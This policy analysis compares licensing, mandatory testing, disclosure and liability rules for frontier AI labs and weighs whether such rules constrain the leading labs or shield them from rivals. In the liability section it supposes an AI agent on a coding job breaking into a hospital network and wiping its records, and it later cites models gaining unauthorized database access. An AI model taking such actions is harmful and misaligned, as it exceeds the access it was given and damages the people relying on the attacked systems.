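# Licensing, mandatory testing, disclosure and liability for frontier AI: which rules bind the leading labs and which protect them

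## What are the four instruments, and on what scales are they compared?

Frontier developers, or frontier labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments began drafting rules for them in earnest in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and some of the companies asked for regulation from the start. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

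Such requests are hard to interpret. A company may say that the technology is dangerous and that everyone building it should meet a common standard because it fears its own product, or because it expects its competitors to struggle with that standard.

Both readings appeared at the start of December 2026, when leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) took the companies at their word that they do not trust themselves to control what they are making. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted that column and added a rival guess, that the companies want rules to secure their position and block newcomers. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regulatory capture, meaning that it would steer regulation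 toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes the Axios reporting, says Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators embedded in the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. He also suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

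The statements alone cannot settle who is right about motives. The rules offer more evidence, because outsiders can estimate how a given rule would affect the lab that supports it and that lab's rivals.

### Licensing, testing, disclosure and liability

Licensing, which lawyers also call ex ante approval, makes it unlawful to train or release a model until a regulator permits it. A current example is the MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill from Adam Schiff that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

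Mandatory testing requires developers to have a model evaluated for specified dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, whether or not a bad result can stop the release. The European Union's AI Act requires this of the developers of the most powerful models, who can run the evaluation themselves or bring in outsiders.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information, such as test results, incidents, or a safety framework. A safety framework is a document that states which dangers a company looks for and what it will do about them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) works this way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as one in which the state trusts companies to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to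 verify the companies' claims.

Liability makes a lab pay for harm, and its two main forms are negligence and strict liability. Suppose an AI agent, given a routine coding job, breaks into a hospital's network and wipes its records. Under negligence, the hospital recovers its losses only if it shows that the lab failed to take reasonable care, say by skipping a containment test that careful developers run. Under strict liability, the hospital needs to show only that the lab's agent caused the loss, however careful the lab was. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

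| Instrument | When it acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Before training or release | A government agency |
| Mandatory testing | Before release, or at set intervals | An evaluator, who may work for the government, a private firm or the lab |
| Disclosure duty | Continuously, with deadlines after an incident | The public and officials, who judge what the lab reports |
| Negligence | After harm | A court, which asks whether the lab took reasonable care |
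| Strict liability | After harm | A court, which asks whether the lab's model caused the harm |

Liability applies after harm occurs, but it can influence what a lab does beforehand. A lab that expects to lose lawsuits has a reason to spend money on prevention, so the prospect of the hospital's claim could have led the lab to pay for the containment test.

The other boundaries between instruments are not sharp either. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that a duty to disclose benchmark scores can work as an audit requirement, and that an audit which the government must review before deployment can work as a license. A practical way to classify hybrids is by what happens after a bad result. If the model cannot be released until an official is satisfied, the rule is in effect a license, whatever the bill's title. The SAFE AI Act combines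 testing with licensing. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before deployment, even internal deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could then block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Amodei's plan is also a hybrid, because its audits are a form of testing and the suggested power to block releases moves it toward licensing.

### The law in December 2026

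Most frontier AI law enacted in the United States consists of disclosure duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, also requires yearly outside audits of the largest companies, as PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) reported. The EU AI Act is in force for general-purpose models and requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. None of these laws routinely requires a regulator's permission for a frontier model. Congress has passed no comprehensive statute, but the three states planned for one. Morrison Foerster's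 *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that developers may meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal proposals, which were the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act with no binding federal safety standards.

### The nearest earlier comparison

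Guha and colleagues, a mostly Stanford group of lawyers and computer scientists, compared four kinds of AI regulation: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Their list only partly matches the one above. Registration means giving the government information about a model, so it is a disclosure duty with a narrower audience. Auditors verify compliance with rules, best practices or standards, so auditing includes some mandatory testing as well as checks on paperwork.

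They mainly asked whether each kind of rule could work, given the technical tools available and the expertise inside government. They concluded that all four have what they call a regulatory alignment problem, which takes two forms. A rule may miss the harm that prompted it. For instance, a licensing threshold set by computing power will overlook small models that perform as well as large ones. A rule's goals may also conflict with one another, as when auditors need demographic data to detect bias but privacy rules discourage collecting it.

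They worried most about licensing's effect on competition. They argued that some rules with industry support may reflect regulatory capture, and that licensing proposals are the starkest case because they can keep others from developing and deploying models, intentionally or not. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier policy brief from the same group, warned that licensing could consolidate market power among a handful of well-resourced companies. The group preferred adverse event reporting and third-party audits under an oversight body like the one that inspects American accounting firms. It advised against a new agency to supervise all of AI.

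In 2024, Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the risk of bioweapons, and they compared chatbot answers with Wikipedia entries to support the point. Two years later, Singer and colleagues described once-hypothetical risks of frontier AI as documented, citing models that had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases. This weakens the argument that frontier models may not need special rules, but it doesn't affect the argument about who can afford a license.

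The larger gap is liability, which is not among the four regimes and comes up only in passing, for example over whether an employer or a software vendor should be liable for a biased hiring tool. Liability is the one instrument that requires no application, audit or filing before a newcomer's first release, and there is no reason to assume that it favors large companies as licensing might.

### Two scales

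A rule's feasibility may not explain why a lab supports it, so two other measures are more useful for that. **Binding strength** is how much a rule changes what the endorsing lab would otherwise have done, and what that costs the lab. **Shielding effect** is how much the rule raises rivals' costs, delays them or keeps them out, relative to its effect on the endorsing lab.

How much a rule binds the leading labs and how much it protects them vary independently. A rule can do both, only one, or neither, and examples of all four combinations are fairly easy to find. Whether a rule hurts or helps a lab therefore doesn't show whether the motive behind it was sincere or cynical.

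A license like the one in the MONITOR Act would both bind the leading labs and protect them from new competitors. The regulator could refuse a leading lab's new model, or delay it for months while competitors caught up. A newcomer would face the same delay without revenue from earlier products to cover the cost, and Guha and colleagues expect established firms to bear such costs more easily.

The yearly audit in Illinois comes close to binding the leading labs without protecting them, because it applies to the largest companies and small rivals don't pay for it. Industry opposition is also some evidence that labs regard outside scrutiny as a real burden, since companies don't usually fight hard against a rule that is easy to meet. Drafters put mandatory third-party evaluation into the New York and California bills and later took it out, and CSIS attributes the fragility of such provisions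 to that opposition.

The best example of shielding with little binding comes from hiring software. New York City requires employers to audit the algorithms they use to select job candidates. Pymetrics, a vendor of such algorithms, had built its own open audit tool and then worked with a political strategy firm to lobby for the law, securing seven cosponsors. A company that has already prepared for audits gives up little when they become compulsory, while its competitors have to catch up. Guha and colleagues document the lobbying but not any sales that rivals lost, so the shielding is a plausible inference from Pymetrics' position.

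Some rules would neither bind the leading labs nor protect them. Anthropic has proposed that legislators adopt a transparency framework requiring disclosure from only the largest developers. CSIS compared nine frameworks and places this one among the lightest. It would have changed little at Anthropic, which had had a published safety policy since 2023, and would hardly have hindered smaller firms, which were exempt.

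### Self-binding and promises

There is one thing that even a rule like Anthropic's would change if a legislature adopted it. The company could no longer stop.

Self-binding means accepting a constraint that one cannot later lift alone. A voluntary promise is not self-binding in this sense. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed not to deploy models that showed a potential for catastrophic misuse. Anthropic wrote that policy and can rewrite it. If the same commitment were in a statute, the company would have to persuade a legislature to change it.

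The difference would matter less if labs reliably kept their promises. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS cites a tracker that graded how well the signatories followed through, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading labs a C or worse. The grades are rough evidence because they come from one group using its own criteria, but they suggest that companies do less than they promise.

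That gap complicates measuring how strongly a law binds. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A law that copies a lab's promise still binds the lab if it was not keeping the promise, or would have dropped it once a competitor pulled ahead. The law's requirements should therefore be compared with what the lab would have done over the following years under commercial pressure, which is harder to observe than what it does today.

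Many rules are self-binding in one respect and promissory in another. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so a lab that supported the law bound itself to that duty. But each developer still decides most of what its framework contains.

Endorsing a bill binds nobody until the bill passes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A lab could have praised the strictest of them with little risk of having to comply with it, and could still have withdrawn its support or lobbied for softer amendments if passage came to look likely.

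## How can a safety rule protect the companies it regulates?

A lab may also endorse a bill because it stands to gain commercially if the bill passes. A safety rule can raise a company's profits even though complying costs money, because those profits depend on its rivals' costs as well as its own.

### A fixed cost weighs less on a large company

In the simplest case, a safety rule protects large companies because complying costs every company the same amount. Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon takes about as much work for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a rule requiring such tests costs each developer $10 million a year. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, a rival with $500 million would spend 2%, and a start-up with $20 million would spend 50%.

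The burden looks different if the cost grows with revenue, or if the law exempts the start-up:

| Illustrative company | Annual revenue | Everyone pays $10 million | Cost grows with revenue | $10 million, start-up exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% ($10 million) | 0.05% |
| Mid-sized rival | $500 million | 2% | 0.05% ($250,000) | 2% |
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0.05% ($10,000) | 0% |

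A fixed compliance cost favors large labs over smaller ones, but a cost proportional to revenue does not. Safety rules often impose both kinds, since a developer writes its safety framework once but has more incidents to investigate as its users multiply. Exempting start-ups from a fixed cost shifts the disadvantage to mid-sized rivals, which may pay as much as a lab forty times their size.

The fixed cost still leaves the leading lab $10 million poorer, so the lab gains from the rule only if it wins enough business from its rivals. If the start-up closed and the leading lab took over all $20 million of its sales, keeping half as profit, the lab would only break even. Getting rid of one tiny competitor would hardly be worth the lobbying. The rule becomes valuable to the lab if it stops dozens of start-ups, or the one that would have grown into a serious rival.

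Revenue is also a poor guide to what AI start-ups can afford, because many spend investors' money for years before they sell much. For a company that has raised enough for a $1 billion training run, the $10 million would add only 1% to its costs. So a fixed cost of this size would do little to protect a frontier lab from the few newcomers able to build a frontier model. It would give more protection against small companies with cheaper, specialized models, if the rule covers them.

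### Raising rivals' costs

A large company can gain by raising its rivals' costs, even if none of them closes. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices to drive competitors out. Predatory pricing loses money at first, and the later profits may never come. But when rivals' costs rise, they cut output at once, and the large firm can immediately raise its price or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm backing it.

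Another example is a wage agreement in the American mining industry. It covered large and small firms alike, but the small firms depended more on labor than the large, mechanized ones. According to the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis, the agreement therefore raised the small firms' costs more.

The model behind the argument has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. At any price, the dominant firm gets whatever demand is left once the small firms have sold as much as they want to. If a rule makes each additional unit more expensive for the small firms, they supply less, and the dominant firm can sell its usual quantity at a higher price. It gains if that price rise is larger than the rise in its own average cost:

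*rivals' added cost per unit ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × r)) > leader's added cost per unit*

Here *m* is the leader's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by *d*% and the small rivals expand by *r*%.

AI subscriptions can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. If the leader has half the market, *d* is 1 and *r* is 2, the leader can raise its price by half of what the rule adds to its rivals' costs. If the rule adds $4 a month to the cost of each rival subscription and 50 cents to each of the leader's, the leader can charge $2 more and keep $1.50 after covering its own added cost, so it profits from the rule at its customers' expense.

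The rule protects the leader only if customers will pay more rather than cancel or switch to a supplier the rule doesn't reach, such as a foreign developer. Otherwise the price barely rises and the leader loses 50 cents. The model also fits a market with one large firm and many small ones better than a market with several large firms, because a rule that costs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the same gives none of them an edge over the other two.

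The $10 million in the earlier example doesn't fit this formula, because a fixed cost doesn't change the cost of one more subscription. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the older theory focused on variable costs. But Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, point out that a company deciding whether to enter a market considers its average cost, which includes fixed costs. A fixed cost can therefore keep a newcomer out even if it doesn't affect the prices of companies already selling. AI safety rules could impose both kinds of cost. Testing a model before release is a fixed cost, while screening every conversation for dangerous requests makes each answer slightly more expensive.

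Salop and colleagues also describe a rule that makes a whole industry richer. If regulation raises the cost of the units that are most expensive to produce, total output falls, the price rises, and every producer may earn more on what it still sells. The rule then works like an agreement to restrict output, which competition law would normally forbid. A rule that limited how much every AI lab could sell might work similarly. This benefit differs from the shielding effect because the labs would gain from their customers rather than from one another.

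### The web after the GDPR

Few studies have measured these effects directly. One of the better ones, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), examines how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, affected the companies that supply websites with technology. The GDPR became enforceable on May 25, 2018.

A typical website relies on outside vendors to sell its advertising, count its visitors or host its videos. The GDPR restricts how these vendors handle visitors' personal data, and a violation can cost a company up to 4% of its global revenue. The researchers scanned 27,303 of the most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, in 14 rounds from just before the deadline until December 2018. They loaded each home page through a connection that made the browser appear to be in France, and recorded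 which vendors the page contacted.

One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its number of vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The market had also become more concentrated. The usual measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose by 17% for all vendors together, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration, which fell slightly among the other vendors.

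In this case the websites chose the winners. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large vendors because those vendors had better products, or because they seemed more likely to comply with the law and so carried less legal risk. Something similar could happen in AI if a hospital chose a leading lab's model over a small developer's because the lab's paperwork looked safer.

By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Weak enforcement may be one reason. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could safely bring their old vendors back.

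The researchers had no control group, because the GDPR also changed how sites outside Europe behaved, and they had only one scan from before the deadline. The first week's figures are still fairly convincing, because three quarters of the drop in vendors came within days of the deadline and it is hard to think of another cause. The December figures are weaker evidence, because vendor use had been growing for years and would probably have grown anyway. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European privacy law and global markets for data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on one dataset.

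The web study applies only loosely to frontier AI. The web had 165 advertising vendors before the GDPR, and a site with fourteen vendors could drop two and keep working. Frontier AI has a handful of labs, and a customer that relies on one model has no spare vendor to drop. The study is more relevant to small developers that sell to cautious customers than to competition among the leading labs. But it does show that one law can both protect and constrain the same company. Google gained market share in 2018, and the French regulator later fined it €100 million and then €150 million over its use of cookies.

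### Influence over what the rule requires

Companies also help to shape the rules that govern them. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally obtain the regulation they are subject to, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought an industry with political power would usually prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of the money. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

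Stigler's most detailed evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. The number of stations a truck served seems to have no bearing on how much it damaged the road. Stigler also compared the limits on four-wheel trucks in 48 states. They were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation. The limits were meant to protect the roads, but the railroads' interests influenced them too.

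Stigler argued that large firms do not always get their way, because politics gives small firms more influence than their market share would. In 1959, for example, the smallest American oil refiners received import quotas three times as generous, relative to their size, as the largest. Exempting small AI developers from safety laws fits this part of his theory. A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, and gives the line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

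Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, applied later versions of the theory to AI. They count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and also results from industry influence, so lobbying that leads to a good law is not capture, and neither is a bad law that no company sought. Their list of captured outcomes is broad:

- The content of a rule may be too weak, or there may be no rule at all. It may also create high barriers to entry, favor particular companies' products, or strike a poor balance between public goals.
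- Officials may fail to enforce a rule, make exceptions for some companies, or enforce it mainly against others.
- The institutions may be at fault, as when an agency has too little money or a weak federal policy displaces stronger state ones.

In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, the opposite of the usual charge against labs that ask for rules. Only three discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason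 has weakened now that the leading labs sell their models on a large scale. The other, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. This objection has held up better, and it is consistent with the 1% in the earlier example.

The experts were much more worried about how companies influence policy:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
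|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or promoting researchers, who then influence policy |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information, or releasing it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to executives and technical experts |
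| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and their coverage |

Agenda-setting matters most for safety rules. A lab that publishes its own safety policy gives legislators a ready-made draft. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example, but add that such influence isn't always harmful. A former congressional staffer said a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, so that it avoids further spending while its competitors have to catch up. Pymetrics' lobbying for hiring audits fits that description closely.

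Seventeen interviews with a non-random sample can show what informed people suspected in early 2024, before most of the current laws existed, but not how often those suspicions were right. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has since looked for signs of influence in published articles. Its *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and finds 249 cases of them in 100 articles from 2023 to 2025, written around the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. The count suggests that attempts at influence are common, but it doesn't establish how many of them changed a law.

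AI safety may be easier to capture than most fields. Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that the potential for capture is enormous because the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high and power is concentrated in a few large firms. Complexity makes officials depend on the labs for information about the labs' own models. High stakes can make people who object to a safety rule look reckless, even if they object only that it favors large companies. And a few large firms can organize more easily than thousands of small ones. These are reasons to examine a rule closely, but they don't show that any particular rule is captured, and the high stakes are also the best reason to have a rule.

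Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws a more radical conclusion. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies, because those companies are well organized and the public is not. He would therefore rely mostly on general law, such as ordinary rules on compensation for harm, which would deny the labs a chance to write rules for themselves. But if the experts in the 2024 interviews were right that many companies would be happy with no special rules, a legislature that does nothing may also be giving the industry what it wants.

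### Why a benefit to the labs doesn't settle the matter

A leading lab's profit from a rule is not enough reason to reject it. Salop and colleagues, who studied how firms exploit regulation, say that a rule can make consumers better off and enrich some producers at the same time. Food safety law, for example, may cost a careless producer more than a careful one, but the careful producer's gain does not justify selling contaminated food.

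The same can be true of AI. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use. Some rules made the product safer and left both companies better off. But a badly designed minimum standard for the company adapting the model reduced overall safety, because the builder could cut its own safety spending and rely on the other company's. These results are theoretical, and the real size of either effect is unknown. But since companies can gain under a good rule, a lab's profit is a bad test of whether a rule is worth having.

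Whether a company would profit from a safety rule doesn't show whether its support is sincere. Economists tell a story about laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers because they could sell more while the stores were shut. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the story to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is useful, but in AI the same company, or even the same person, can play both roles. An executive may be frightened of what the next model could do and also notice that a license would be harder for a start-up to get.

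Accusations of capture can be self-interested too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives that name to the tactic of alleging capture to block regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies whose warnings about capture serve their own interests, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

Salop and colleagues propose a fairly good test, which is to check whether a rule could plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in monopoly profits. If it couldn't, a company that supports the rule must have some other motive. The test largely rules out the monopoly-profit motive for the yearly audit in Illinois, because small rivals don't have to pay for it. A lab that supports such an audit still may not be sincere, since it may want good publicity or hope to head off a stricter law.

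## Could regulation give AI labs a moat that their technology does not?

A company gains most from a protective rule when little else protects it. Critics have argued since 2023 that the leading AI labs are in this position because their technology is easy to copy, and that they therefore want the government to give them a moat, a durable barrier that protects a firm's profits from competitors. *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats*, a 2023 blog post, argued that licensing would make the big labs' investments safer by keeping out domestic competitors who obey the law.

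Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The leading labs have no durable technical advantage.
2. Regulation would burden the rivals who threaten them.
3. Those rivals could not escape the regulation.
4. The labs would gain more from their rivals' trouble than they would lose by complying.

It is fairly easy to find a rival for which any one of these is true, but the argument works only if all four are true of the same rival.

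### How long a technical lead lasts

The first premise became famous through a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau thought that open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks hobbyists were adapting it on their laptops. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of changes to a model instead of retraining all of it, and which cost about $100 each time. In one comparison that Sernau cited, people liked the answers of a model trained for about $100 at least as much as ChatGPT's more than half the time. He concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

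Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo even as they published it. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) pointed to later research showing that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated it well on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. Sernau wanted Google to publish some of its own models and lead the open-source community. He did not propose regulation, but critics connected the memo to licensing after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licensing to Congress later that month.

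Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are still slightly behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

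The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where models can do obvious damage. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performed like the closed models of six to seven months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, looked at slightly older models and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

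Benchmarks probably make the open models look closer to the leading labs' models than they are. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that an earlier Kimi model outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own tests. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

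Cloutier and colleagues also found that closed labs gain a lead with each advance and lose it once others work out how the advance was made. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and about five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of AI agents. Each technical lead is therefore short-lived, as the first premise requires. But the closed labs have kept gaining new ones, and their ability to do so could itself be a moat.

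### Barriers that exist without regulation

Vipra and Korinek expected a handful of companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it, for several reasons. Training a frontier model is expensive (they cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4), but answering one more question costs little, so a lab with many customers has a lower average cost than a newcomer. Few researchers can build such models, and a newcomer must often hire them away from the leaders. Large technology companies hold private data that others can't get, and Microsoft and Google can sell AI inside office software that their customers already use.

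Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra revised the picture in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They counted 16 labs that had surpassed the original GPT-4. The top-ranked model beat the second in only about 55% of head-to-head comparisons, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter.

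The barriers kept out companies without billions of dollars but did little to protect those already in the market from one another. The leaders' position has since improved. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues were describing an OpenAI–Anthropic duopoly and put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. That figure doesn't show whether Anthropic is profitable, but it suggests the company has some defense against competitors.

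Chinese labs don't fit this account well. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If computing power were the main barrier, Kimi should be much more than three months behind. One explanation is copying, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, attributed much of the apparent Chinese progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the followers can stay close to the leaders cheaply but would find it harder to pass them.

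The first premise is about half right. The labs' know-how leaks within months, but their money, computing power and customers protect them from most newcomers. Those assets protect them much less from each other or from a foreign developer that gives its model away.

### Which rivals a rule would reach

Suppose the United States imposed a costly safety rule on everyone who develops advanced AI models. The effect on a leading lab would depend on which rival it was worried about:

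| Rival | Threat to a leading lab | Does the rule reach it? | Effect on the leading lab's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier lab | Strong | Yes, at a similar cost | Little change |
| A domestic start-up | Usually weak, unless it has billions to spend | Yes, unless it is exempt | Some protection |
| A foreign developer of open-weight models | Strong, especially on price | Hardly | Possibly weaker |

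Other frontier labs are the leader's most dangerous competitors, but the second premise does not hold for them, because the rule would cost them no more than it costs the leader.

The argument fits start-ups better. Vipra and Korinek warn that because fixed compliance costs weigh more on newcomers, calls for regulation from the heads of Google and OpenAI could cement those companies' position, whatever their intentions. But most start-ups don't threaten a frontier lab, and one rich enough to do so can afford the compliance costs. Delay may matter more to such a company than fees. If a regulator had made xAI wait six months for permission to release its model, xAI would have taken 23 months to reach third place instead of 17, while OpenAI earned money throughout from GPT-4, which was already on sale.

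A start-up can also avoid the cost of training from scratch by adapting someone else's model. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi, as Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported. Frontier laws usually define a developer by training compute and revenue, so they may not apply at all to a small company that adapts a downloaded model.

The third premise does not hold for foreign open-weight developers. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told congressional investigators that they had paid the developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

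A rule aimed at developers would be hard to enforce here. Congress could forbid Alibaba from releasing an untested model in the United States, and Alibaba might comply to protect any other business it has there. A smaller developer with no American business could ignore a similar order. Either way, the copies already on Airbnb's servers would keep working.

### Why a domestic rule could weaken domestic labs

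If the rule doesn't cover foreign developers, the fourth premise is also in doubt, because customers can switch to foreign models when American prices rise. In the earlier subscription example, the leader profited from a rule that cost it 50 cents a subscription because it could raise its price by $2. That assumed customers would cut their purchases by 1% for every 1% rise in price. Suppose instead that customers can easily download good foreign models, and so cut their purchases from American suppliers by 9% for every 1% rise. By the same formula, the leader can raise its price by only 40 cents, so it loses 10 cents on every subscription. With these invented numbers, the leader loses money from the rule once customers cut their purchases by more than 7% for every 1% rise in price.

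Low prices seem to draw customers to open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a common index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla promotes open source, but the House committees, which want Americans to use fewer Chinese models, also named cost as a reason those models have spread.

A delay could hurt the labs more than a fee. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on November 4. If a mandatory review had delayed every American release by 90 days, Fable 5.1 would have come out on November 30, nearly four weeks after a downloadable model that matched it. Customers pay the labs for a lead of two or three months, which a review of that length could eliminate.

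That calculation assumes Moonshot would have kept to its schedule. If Chinese developers learn from American models, holding back American releases would also delay the Chinese ones, and the American labs would lose less of their lead. Nobody outside these companies can say how much less, since it depends on how much of Kimi's ability came from copying.

American open-weight developers would be worse off than the closed labs. Amazon can easily pay for tests of Ergo, but it can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them, or stop a user from removing the safeguards. A regulator that required either would in effect ban open weights. The closed labs would then no longer have to compete with Ergo, but customers who wanted a model they could run themselves would still have Kimi, which is stronger than Ergo.

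### Restricting the customers instead

The US government can't enforce its rules on Moonshot, but it could forbid American companies such as Airbnb to use Chinese models. These companies have American offices, bank accounts and lawyers, so most of them would presumably obey. The ban would place no burden on the leading labs, which would have no tests to run and no releases to delay. Every customer who switched to them would be a clear gain, so the fourth premise would hold without any calculation.

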